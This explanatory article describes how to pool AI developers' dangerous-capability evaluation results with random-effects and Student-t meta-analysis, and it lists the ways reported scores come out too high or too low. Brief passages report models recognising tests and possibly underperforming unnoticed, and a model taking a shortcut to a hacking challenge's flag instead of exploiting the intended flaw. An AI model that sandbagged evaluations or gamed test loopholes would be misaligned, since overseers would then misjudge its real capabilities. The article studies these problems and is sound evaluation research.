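# Pooling dangerous-capability results from several AI developers with heavy-tailed error models

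## What does it mean to pool evaluation results from several developers?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a hospital's computers. Developers run most of these tests on their own models. They publish the results in documents called system cards, usually when a model comes out, and use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. A result that a developer measured and published about its own model is called a self-report.

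Developers' test results for their own models can be too high or too low. A tester who puts little effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts and repeated attempts, will record a score below what the model can do. A model trained on the test questions may score above its actual ability. When several developers report on the same kind of danger, meta-analysis, a branch of statistics, can combine their results into one figure, as it does for drug trials in medicine. In a standard meta-analysis, a single stray report can shift the combined figure a long way. Statisticians reduce this effect by using a heavy-tailed distribution, usually the Student-t, which gives extreme values much more probability than the normal distribution does.

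As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a pooled estimate of a dangerous capability made this way. The statistical methods come mostly from medicine, the evidence about self-reports comes from AI companies and their outside testers, and applying those methods to that evidence is still a proposal.

### What developers report

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind evaluates dangerous capabilities. The developer picks a suite of tasks that stand in for a kind of misuse, tries to make the model score highly on them, and compares the score with the level at which misuse could occur. The aim is typically to argue that the model lacks the capability and needs no special safeguards, so a falsely low score is more dangerous than a falsely high one.

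In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic reported a score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images on which human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic had just updated its version of the test, and the card gives old and new scores for two earlier models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59. The two models swapped places although neither had changed. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter for the risk, which is probably right.

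In cybersecurity, the headline result is a category. OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks. OpenAI puts a model at that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. There are also test scores behind the category. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber test.

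For AI research, the worry is that models will automate the work of building better models. On this risk, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a value of 161.98 (95% confidence interval 158.20 to 169.00) on a general capability index adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic also judged that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that was attributable to AI.

A meta-analysis cannot average a proportion, a category and an index value together, because it needs numbers on a common scale, each with a measure of its uncertainty.

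### Standard errors, weights and the normal random-effects model

The standard error is the size of the chance error in one reported result, as the reporter states it. For a proportion p of right answers on n separate questions, it is √(p(1−p)/n), so a score of 0.58 on a 100-question test has a standard error of about 0.05. If a developer gives a 95% interval instead, dividing its width by 3.92 gives a fair approximation. Anthropic's index interval is 10.8 points wide, so the standard error is about 2.8, but this single number doesn't show that the interval extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it.

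The standard error covers only chance error, so a developer who used a weak prompt on every question can have a tiny standard error and a badly wrong score.

The simplest way to pool is to weight each report by the inverse of its variance, 1/s², where s is the standard error. For example, if two invented reports on a shared scale give 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05 and 0.60 with a standard error of 0.10, their weights are 400 and 100. The weighted average is 0.52, with a standard error of 1/√500, or about 0.045. This is the most precise weighted average of the two, provided that both reports measure exactly the same quantity and differ only by chance.

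That proviso rarely holds for AI developers, or for hospitals. The random-effects model drops it by letting each report have its own true value:

y_i = θ_i + e_i, where e_i is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s_i

θ_i is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ

Here y_i is the result that developer i reports, θ_i is the true value behind it, and e_i is chance error. The true values scatter around the pooled estimate, μ, and the between-developer spread, τ, measures how widely they scatter. *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random-effects normality assumption* (Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2025) presents the model in this form and notes that analysts usually treat the standard errors as known.

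Each report now gets the weight 1/(s_i² + τ²). If τ is 0.10 in the invented example, the weights become 80 and 50, the pooled estimate moves to 0.54, and its standard error nearly doubles to 0.088. The weights become more equal as τ grows, because even a precise measurement of one developer's θ_i is only one draw from a widely spread distribution. Analysts have to estimate τ from the reports, and with three or four developers they will estimate it badly.

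When τ is large, the pooled estimate can also be far from the true effects in most individual studies. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues simulated two sets of studies whose true effects had the same mean, 0.5, but variances of 0.0001 and 2.63. The pooled estimate was 0.52 for both sets. In the first set, every study's true effect was close to that value. In the second, hardly any were, and a normal distribution with that mean and variance puts about 38% of the true effects below zero.

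Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card contains a small example of the problem that leads statisticians to use heavy-tailed distributions. Chemistry experts rated how much the model helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, which put it on a par with a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. The average is 2, which none of them gave. Under a normal distribution with a modest spread, a value as far out as that 0 is nearly impossible, so the fitted μ shifts toward it and the fitted τ grows. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues describe replacing the normal distribution of θ_i with a Student-t as the simplest way to accommodate such values.

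### Log-odds and log ratios

Raw proportions are awkward to pool because they are bounded by 0 and 1, unlike a normal distribution, and their standard errors shrink near those bounds. On a 100-question test, a score of 0.58 has a standard error of 0.049, while a score of 0.98 has a standard error of 0.014. Inverse-variance weighting would therefore give the 0.98 about twelve times as much weight, only because the test was too easy for the model.

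Analysts usually convert a proportion p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), before pooling. The virology score of 0.58 becomes 0.32 and the experts' 0.221 becomes −1.26. The gap of 1.58 means the model's odds of a right answer were nearly five times the experts'. On this scale the standard error is 1/√(np(1−p)), which is 0.20 for the 0.58 and 0.71 for the 0.98, so the near-perfect score now has the smaller weight. This is sensible because a test on which a model gets almost everything right provides little information about how far the model's ability extends beyond it.

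A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so it cannot be converted directly. A common fix is to add half a right answer and half a wrong one. A score of 100% then becomes 4.4 on a test with 40 tasks and 6.7 on a test with 400, a difference due entirely to the length of the test. Analysts can avoid this fix by modelling the counts of right and wrong answers directly, but they still cannot tell from a perfect score how much harder a task the model could have managed.

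Uplift trials call for a different conversion. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, and its result is naturally expressed as a ratio. *Section 2*, an outside summary of an Anthropic system card, lists a virology trial in which mean scores ran from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent, a ratio of about 2.5. Averaging raw ratios can be misleading. If AI help doubles performance in one trial and halves it in another, the mean ratio is 1.25, which looks like a benefit, but the logarithms of the two ratios, 0.69 and −0.69, average to zero. Bounded scores also limit how large the ratio can be. If the control group scores 0.60 out of 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67. For such outcomes, analysts often compare log-odds between the two groups instead.

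### What the pooled estimate stands for

We can compute a μ from any list of numbers with standard errors, but whether that μ is meaningful depends on what the θ_i have in common. For AI developers, the θ_i have enough in common in three cases.

**Several parties run the same test on the same model.** Here μ is the score that a typical competent tester gets from the model, and τ reflects differences in elicitation, software and grading. Weak elicitation only lowers scores, so if it is the main source of error, the highest careful result may be closer to the model's real ability than the average is.

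Results reported for "the same model" may come from different versions of it. Anthropic ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house and gave outside evaluators a version trained against harmful answers, a version without that training, or both. Outside evaluators are also not always independent of the developer. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. METR relied mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. Inverse-variance weighting assumes that the errors in different reports are unrelated, but an assessor who uses the developer's information may repeat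 some of the developer's errors.

**Several developers run comparable uplift trials.** This case is the closest to pooling trials in medicine. Each θ_i is the true effect of one developer's model on people's performance, μ is the average effect across such models, and τ reflects both real differences between models and differences between trials. Pooling makes sense only if the trials use similar tasks, similar participants and the same kind of control group. A trial that gives its control group a search engine measures a different effect from one that gives it nothing. Models also improve quickly, so an average over two years of trials does not describe the models in current use.

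**Each developer's self-report has an independent retest to go with it.** The quantity to pool is then the difference between the two:

d_i = log-odds of the self-report − log-odds of the retest

If the two results come from separate runs, the standard error of d_i is √(s_i² + r_i²), where r_i is the standard error of the retest. The pooled estimate μ is the average reporting error, and τ measures how much that error varies between developers. A negative μ means that developers on average report too low. The subtraction cancels out the model's ability, so one developer can contribute a virology test and another a cyber test, as long as each pair of results shares its model and questions and it is reasonable to expect similar errors in the two fields. The average error is also the most useful thing to know when deciding how far to trust the next system card. However, this method misses any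 error that the retester shares with the developer. If both use the same weak prompt, d_i is zero even though both results are wrong.

Usable pairs of results are scarce. In September, Anthropic judged that it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a METR report from early November that put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and potentially as much as 3. We can't subtract one result from the other, because the first is a judgment about whether a threshold was met and the second is a number. They also date from different months in a year of fast change.

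Most of what developers publish fits none of these arrangements. It consists of different models' scores on different in-house tests, and such scores have no common μ. Suppose that a model's log-odds of success equal its ability minus the difficulty of the test, θ_i = a_i − b_i. If every developer tests only its own model on only its own test, the data give information only about these differences. A strong model on a hard test and a weak model on an easy one can have the same θ_i, and averaging can't separate ability from difficulty. Pooling the scores therefore estimates an industry average of ability minus difficulty, which drops when one company adopts a harder test even if no model changes.

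Sharing a test removes the b_i problem, so a mean of Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores on ExploitBench, which both use, would have a definite meaning. But it would still be an average over different products. Even two models from one company can differ widely. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. An attacker would choose the most capable model available, so the average is the wrong summary for judging the threat. A heavy-tailed analysis could make this worse by treating the score of the one really dangerous model as an outlier and discounting it.

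### Who shares results, and whether anyone pools them

The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Forum announced that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information about flaws in models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Evaluation results would fall into the last category.

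Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists improving their own evaluations and safety research among those purposes, but describes no procedure for combining results. A February 2026 *Progress Update* from the Forum reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for biological and cyber prompts that have both harmless and harmful uses, and it plans to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership. Common datasets could in time give developers the common tests that pooling needs.

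No title in the Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, describes a pooled result. The list includes taxonomies of evaluations, papers on thresholds and a proposal for how to report biological safety tests. The exchange is confidential, so members may compare scores in private, but there is no public sign that they do, or that anyone else pools the scores.

Other arrangements affect who could supply a second measurement. The US government had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute their new models before release, but has since reversed that request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, which The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI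 Safety Group Takes Shape* says they hope to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for certifying outside auditors. Shared testing standards would make developers' results easier to compare, but they could also lead every developer to make the same mistake, which is harder to detect than mistakes that differ between developers.

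Among existing proposals, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, comes closest to producing paired retests. It asks each frontier company to embed several independent evaluation organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. If evaluators ran the same test on the same model and reported those differences as numbers with standard errors, the differences would be the d_i.

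## How do reported results come to be too high or too low?

The best-documented errors in dangerous-capability results are scores that are too low because the testers did not elicit the model's full capabilities. Scores can also be too high, but the causes are often harder to measure from outside.

### Weak elicitation, missing tools and single attempts

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research problems built by METR, each of which takes a skilled person several hours. A score of 0 matches a poor but working solution that the model is given at the start, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a modified version of four of the tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 0.24, and on the model before it, which averaged 0.21. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the older model on the same four tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for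 that model was about ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic warned that differences in infrastructure made its scores not directly comparable with METR's, but a reader who took 0.21 as the older model's limit would have greatly underestimated it.

A cyber test from Meta shows how much of such a gap can come from tools and how much from extra attempts. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) gave models the source code of small flawed programs and asked for an input that would exploit the flaw. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. On the buffer-overflow tasks, which involve feeding a program more data than it has room for, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. The Meta team concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

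Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google, then reran the test in Project Naptime, a set-up that gave the model space to reason, a code browser, Python and a debugger. With Meta's original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on one attempt and 0.20 on the best of 20. With the tools, it scored 0.71 on one attempt and 1.00 on the best of ten. Most of the rise therefore came from the tools. Adding one sentence that told the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it also raised the score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

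Meta was testing another company's model, so the 0.05 was not strictly a self-report, but a developer could make the same mistake with its own model. The perfect score did not mean that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought such models still needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work. The conclusion drawn from the low score may well have been right, even though the score was poor evidence for it.

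The number of attempts made a bigger difference in Google DeepMind's RE-Bench result for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15. It then rescored the test to give the model credit for several attempts, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 0.73. Under the new method, the model had 32 hours per task, as either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and DeepMind counted the best run. For one task, DeepMind used the average instead, because the model couldn't see its own score and so couldn't have known which run was best.

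These scores are now out of date. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a compilation of METR's run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 97% of the time. A test that easy for the model can also hide poor elicitation, because the model will pass even with a weak set-up.

The effect of extra attempts is simple to calculate if the attempts are independent. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

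1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task on 3% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once is 26% with 10 attempts and 78% with 50. Two developers who allow different numbers of attempts can therefore report very different scores for equally able models. The same problem can arise within one company. On one set of cyber challenges, DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts and earlier models only 10 to 30, so some of the apparent progress may have come from the extra attempts.

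Good elicitation also takes time, which testers often lack before a release. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, the model did no better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. A little work on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

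More recent evidence suggests that scaffolds remain a large source of error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks of general agent tasks, such as coding and web browsing. They estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale where 1 means that only lasting differences between models affect the ranking. Rankings of a model together with its scaffold scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. In their analysis, the error variance in a ranking of models is

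σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_IMA/(n_i n_a)

where n_i is the number of tasks and n_a the number of scaffolds. The three variances describe how far a model's performance depends on the task, on the scaffold, and on the particular combination of the two (together with leftover chance). More tasks shrink the first and last terms but leave the middle one alone. Even an infinite number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

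A standard error based on the number of tasks leaves out error from the scaffold, so a meta-analysis can give far too much weight to a developer who runs a thousand tasks through one scaffold.

Sometimes the testers leave out tools that a real user would have. In its tests of practical biology skills, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet neither a search engine nor bioinformatics software.

Uplift trials also have an elicitation problem, because the result depends on how well the participants use the model. In Anthropic's trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants spent 12 hours over two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, without any guidance on using their tools. Anthropic employees averaged 27% without the model and 57% with it, and one employee who had it scored 91%. That person may have used the model unusually well or may have known more biology to begin with. Anthropic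 compared the average improvement, about 2.1 times, with its limit of 2.8 times. A trial with practised users might have come closer to that limit.

### Refusals and recognised tests

Safety training can lower a score without lowering ability. A model that refuses to answer a question about growing a virus gets no marks for it, even if it knows the answer. If a model could answer 60% of the questions correctly but refuses a random quarter of them, it will score 45%, but an attacker who gets around the refusals can still get correct answers to 60%.

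Developers can keep refusals from lowering a model's scores by testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. Anthropic ran its cyber tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both this version and the one with safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely reported results for both versions. OpenAI did for its o1 model, but Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta described some of the models in a later cyber study as "without guardrails", but those models still refused requests.

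Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the public versions, so their retests could produce the same refusals as the developer's test and miss the error. If most developers' scores are too low for this reason, the pooled estimate will also be too low.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model could underperform in a test without anyone noticing.

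### Best-of-many scoring, shortcuts and leaked questions

Counting the best of many attempts is fair when the user can tell which attempt worked. An attacker who tries 50 exploits can see which one works, but someone with 50 different laboratory protocols has no such quick check. Counting the one correct protocol as a success will therefore overstate how much the model would help.

Developers' partial solution is to let software choose the answer. For GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 256 responses to each question and used a trained scoring model to pick one, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. Google's model card lists the result as 84.8%, against 78.2% for a single attempt. For Grok 3, taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised the GPQA score from 80.2% to 84.6%, and the score on a mathematics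 competition from 77.3% to 93.3%. These higher figures are real results for a system that uses more computation, but comparing them with another developer's single-attempt scores introduces an error. Epoch AI's results page, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, gives 79% on GPQA, which agrees with Anthropic's single-attempt figure.

Models can also pass a test without the skill it is meant to measure. In one of Anthropic's hacking challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched the file system and found the secret text that counts as proof of success, without exploiting the intended flaw. Glazunov and Brand found that many of the programs in Meta's memory-corruption test crashed on almost any odd character. When they removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit such loopholes more often.

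Test questions in the training data have a similar effect. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and gets the others right with probability p, its score will be

m + (1 − m)p

If p is 0.50, memorising a tenth of the test raises the score by five percentage points. Outsiders can seldom measure m, the memorised share, because they don't know what is in the training data. Repeating the test doesn't reveal it either, because the memorised answers raise the score each time. The usual defence is to use new questions. Meta generated its test programs artificially, and Anthropic commissioned some of its hacking challenges from outside experts so that the challenges could not be in the training data.

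### Selective reporting

A developer can also publish a misleading score by selecting it from several honestly measured ones. Suppose a team tries five equally good prompts, whose scores differ only by independent chance errors, and publishes the highest score. On average, that score will be 1.16 standard errors too high, or about 3.5 points if the standard error is three points. Readers can't detect this bias from the published score alone.

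A developer may be tempted to choose its lowest score on a dangerous-capability test, because a high score can oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release, whereas on a general science test it has a commercial reason to choose the highest. If it does choose the lowest, the same arithmetic makes the published score 3.5 points too low. I know of no measurement of how often this happens.

Some results never appear, or appear late. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card. A card with test results was available by May. Meta summed up its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which said that it had not detected a meaningful uplift. Bowen and colleagues found no dangerous-capability results from DeepSeek or Alibaba. A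 heavy-tailed model can give less weight to an unusual report, but it cannot correct for results that developers never published.

### Epoch AI's retest of eight developers

The cases above attracted attention because the gaps were large, so they are a poor guide to the typical error. Epoch AI made a more systematic comparison. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and compared its own result with the published score. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

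| Model | Published score | Epoch's retest | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

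Weighting each gap by the inverse square of Epoch's standard error gives a mean of about 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.9. The 95% interval runs from roughly −1.1 to 2.5, so there is little sign of exaggeration on average, and a large average exaggeration is unlikely. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral endorsed. Excluding that result, the mean gap is 1.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0.

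Epoch found no significant gap for any single model, but a published score would have had to be wrong by about four to six points to count as significant, so smaller errors could have been missed.

The gaps are also surprisingly small. None is larger than Epoch's standard error, although chance alone should put two or three of the eight beyond it. This is probably because most of the standard error comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so this part of the error largely cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The 0.9 is therefore probably too large in that respect, although it also leaves out the chance error in the developers' own runs.

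Such close agreement is less likely on dangerous-capability tests. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions that a model can answer without tools, so two testers can do little differently. The result of a hacking test depends on the scaffold, the tools and the number of attempts, which together raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 1.00. Refusals are also less of a problem on ordinary science questions.

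Developers also have a stronger incentive to elicit good performance on GPQA, because they advertise those scores, than on dangerous-capability tests, where a high score brings little commercial gain. Anyone with access to the model can check its GPQA score, whereas many dangerous-capability tests are private. Epoch's retest used the same questions, so it would miss any inflation from memorisation. Finally, the comparison covers models released between 2023 and 2025. The best GPQA Diamond score on Epoch AI's site is now 97%, which leaves little room for developers' scores to differ.

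### What model reports leave out

Analysts could correct for some of these errors if developers described their tests fully. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks how fully they do this by comparing the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what a report should contain about chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two analysts judged each item separately. All three authors then settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

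Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were each met in full or in part by at least one test, but the best-described tests met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. None of the reports met the remaining seven, which include giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

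The three companies left out different things. All of them reported some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for it and the only one to leave out the human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six chemical and biological results, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

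These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, so other companies' reports were probably worse at the time. Reporting may have improved since, and it seemed to the authors to be getting more detailed. When a report omits a confidence interval, a meta-analyst may have to reconstruct the standard error from the number of questions. A missing account of elicitation is harder to make up for, because the analyst can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

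The answer format can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI ran the virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must select every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An analyst who pooled o3's 59% with another developer's score from the harder format would treat a difference in format as a difference between models.

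## How does a Student-t model reduce the weight of a discordant report?

Suppose that seven parties run the same hacking test on the same AI model. Six report success rates of 40, 42, 43, 44, 45 and 47%, and the seventh reports 15%. Each states a standard error of 3 percentage points. The 15% is a discordant report, meaning one that lies far from the others given its standard error, whatever the reason. For example, the seventh tester may not have given the model a debugger. We can use raw percentages here because six of the seven results lie near the middle of the scale.

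### What the normal model does with the seven reports

The seven reports have equal standard errors, so their random-effects weights, 1/(s² + τ²), are also equal, and the pooled estimate is the plain mean, 39.4%. Without the seventh report, it would be 43.5%. The pooled estimate is lower than all six of the reports that agree with each other and 24 points higher than the seventh.

The discordant report has an even larger effect on the spread, and it makes the 95% interval more than three times as wide. The variance of the seven results is 121. Chance error accounts for 3² = 9 of that, which leaves 112 for real differences, so τ is √112, or about 10.6 points. The standard error of the pooled estimate is √(121/7), or 4.2, and the 95% interval runs from about 31 to 48%. The six agreeing reports have a variance of only 5.9, which is less than chance alone would usually produce, so for them τ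 is zero and the interval runs from 41.1 to 45.9%.

A large τ widens the interval but does not reduce the discordant report's pull on the mean. The seventh report keeps one-seventh of the weight however far it lies from the others, and if it had been 0% instead of 15%, the mean would have dropped to 37.3%. A large τ also makes the discordant report harder to notice. The 15% lies 9.5 standard errors from the mean of the other six, but only 2.2 standard deviations from the centre of the fitted distribution, which is unusual but not alarming.

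A report with an understated standard error can distort the pooled estimate more. Suppose the seventh tester states a standard error of 1 point instead of 3, perhaps after running many more questions through the same bad set-up. If the analyst assumes that all seven testers measured the same quantity, and so weights by 1/s² alone, that report gets 60% of the weight and the pooled estimate falls to 26.4%. The random-effects model limits this distortion because a large τ makes the weights nearly equal again. Its estimate stays at about 39%, but τ rises to about 11 with restricted maximum likelihood, or about 18 with the older DerSimonian–Laird method.

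### A normal distribution with an uncertain variance

The normal density falls in proportion to exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the centre in standard deviations. A result 9.4 or more standard deviations out therefore has a probability below one in a hundred billion billion.

The Student-t density falls much more slowly:

f(y) = (C/σ) × (1 + d²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), where d = (y − μ)/σ

Here μ is the centre, σ is the scale, and ν, the degrees of freedom, sets how heavy the tails are. The constant C = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (√(νπ) Γ(ν/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, makes the total probability equal to 1. When ν is 4, C is 0.375. Far from the centre, the density falls roughly as 1/d^(ν+1), where d is the distance from the centre, or as 1/d^5 when ν is 4. A result at least 9.4 scale units out then has a probability of about 1 in 1,400, which is still rare but no longer so improbable that it dominates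 the fit. As ν grows, the distribution approaches the normal.

We can also build the Student-t distribution in two steps. We first draw a positive number g from a gamma distribution with mean 1, whose shape and rate are both ν/2. We then draw the report from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/g. Most reports get a g near 1, so their variance is close to σ². Occasionally g is very small, which makes the variance very large, and the report can fall far from μ. If we don't observe g, the reports follow a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom.

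This construction gives the model a natural meaning when the stated standard errors are unreliable. Cowan (2018), in *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters*, starts from a common situation in particle physics, where experimenters have to guess the size of some of their own errors. Cowan treats each stated variance as an estimate that is itself subject to error. If r is the relative uncertainty in a stated standard error, the result is a Student-t distribution with

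ν = 1/(2r²)

Setting ν = 4 corresponds to standard errors that are uncertain by about 35%, and ν = 12.5 to an uncertainty of 20%.

Developers' standard errors seem a good candidate for this treatment, since they usually leave out error from the choice of scaffold. However, Cowan's model assumes that the stated variances are right on average, with some too small and others too large. If every developer leaves out the same kind of error, the stated values will all be too small, and heavy tails alone won't correct them. The analyst also has to enlarge the scale, and can use τ to do so.

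Cowan also shows why enlarging every error bar isn't enough. In one example, five measurements lie close to 10, and then the middle one moves to 20. With an almost normal model, the average moves from 10.00 to 12.00. If the model treats the standard errors as 20% uncertain, the average moves only to 10.75. Keeping the normal model and inflating the uncertain part of each error by 20% leaves the average at 12.00, with a slightly wider interval. The normal interval also has the same width whether or not the middle measurement agrees with the others, while the heavy-tailed interval widens from ±0.65 to ±0.78 when it disagrees.

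### Deriving the weights

The weight of a report in the Student-t model follows from the two-step construction. Suppose that we know μ and σ and have seen a report at distance d. The probability of that report, given g, is proportional to g^(1/2) × exp(−g d²/2), because the report is normal with variance σ²/g. The gamma distribution of g is proportional to g^(ν/2 − 1) × exp(−νg/2). Multiplying them gives

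g^((ν+1)/2 − 1) × exp(−g(ν + d²)/2)

This is another gamma distribution, with shape (ν+1)/2 and rate (ν+d²)/2. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate, so the expected value of g is

w = (ν + 1)/(ν + d²)

A Student-t model multiplies each report's usual inverse-variance weight by w = (ν+1)/(ν+d²), where ν is the degrees of freedom and d is the report's distance from the centre in scale units. For a report at the centre, w is (ν+1)/ν, which is 1.25 when ν is 4. At a distance of one scale unit, w is 1, so the report has the same weight as in the normal model. Reports further out get less weight, and at large distances w falls approximately as 1/d².

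The same formula comes from maximising the likelihood directly. The derivative of ln f(y) with respect to μ is w(y − μ)/σ². Setting the sum of these derivatives to zero gives

μ = Σ(w_i y_i/σ_i²) / Σ(w_i/σ_i²)

So μ is a weighted average, but the weights depend on the distances, which depend on μ. The analyst gets round this circularity by alternating between the two:

1. Start with a provisional μ, such as the mean or the median.
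2. Compute each report's distance d and weight w.
3. Compute a new μ as the weighted average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until μ stops changing.

Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. In the seven-report example, with ν = 4 and the scale fixed at the stated standard error of 3, μ starts at the mean of 39.43 and moves to 42.48, 43.07, 43.19 and 43.21 before settling at 43.22. The first round does most of the work, because even from the wrong starting point the 15% report is more than 8 scale units away, while none of the others is more than 2.6. The final weights are:

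| Reported result (%) | Distance d | Weight w | Share of total weight | Share in the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1.07 | 0.97 | 14.4% | 14.3% |
| 42 | −0.41 | 1.20 | 17.8% | 14.3% |
| 43 | −0.07 | 1.25 | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| 44 | 0.26 | 1.23 | 18.2% | 14.3% |
| 45 | 0.59 | 1.15 | 17.0% | 14.3% |
| 47 | 1.26 | 0.89 | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 15 | −9.41 | 0.05 | 0.8% | 14.3% |

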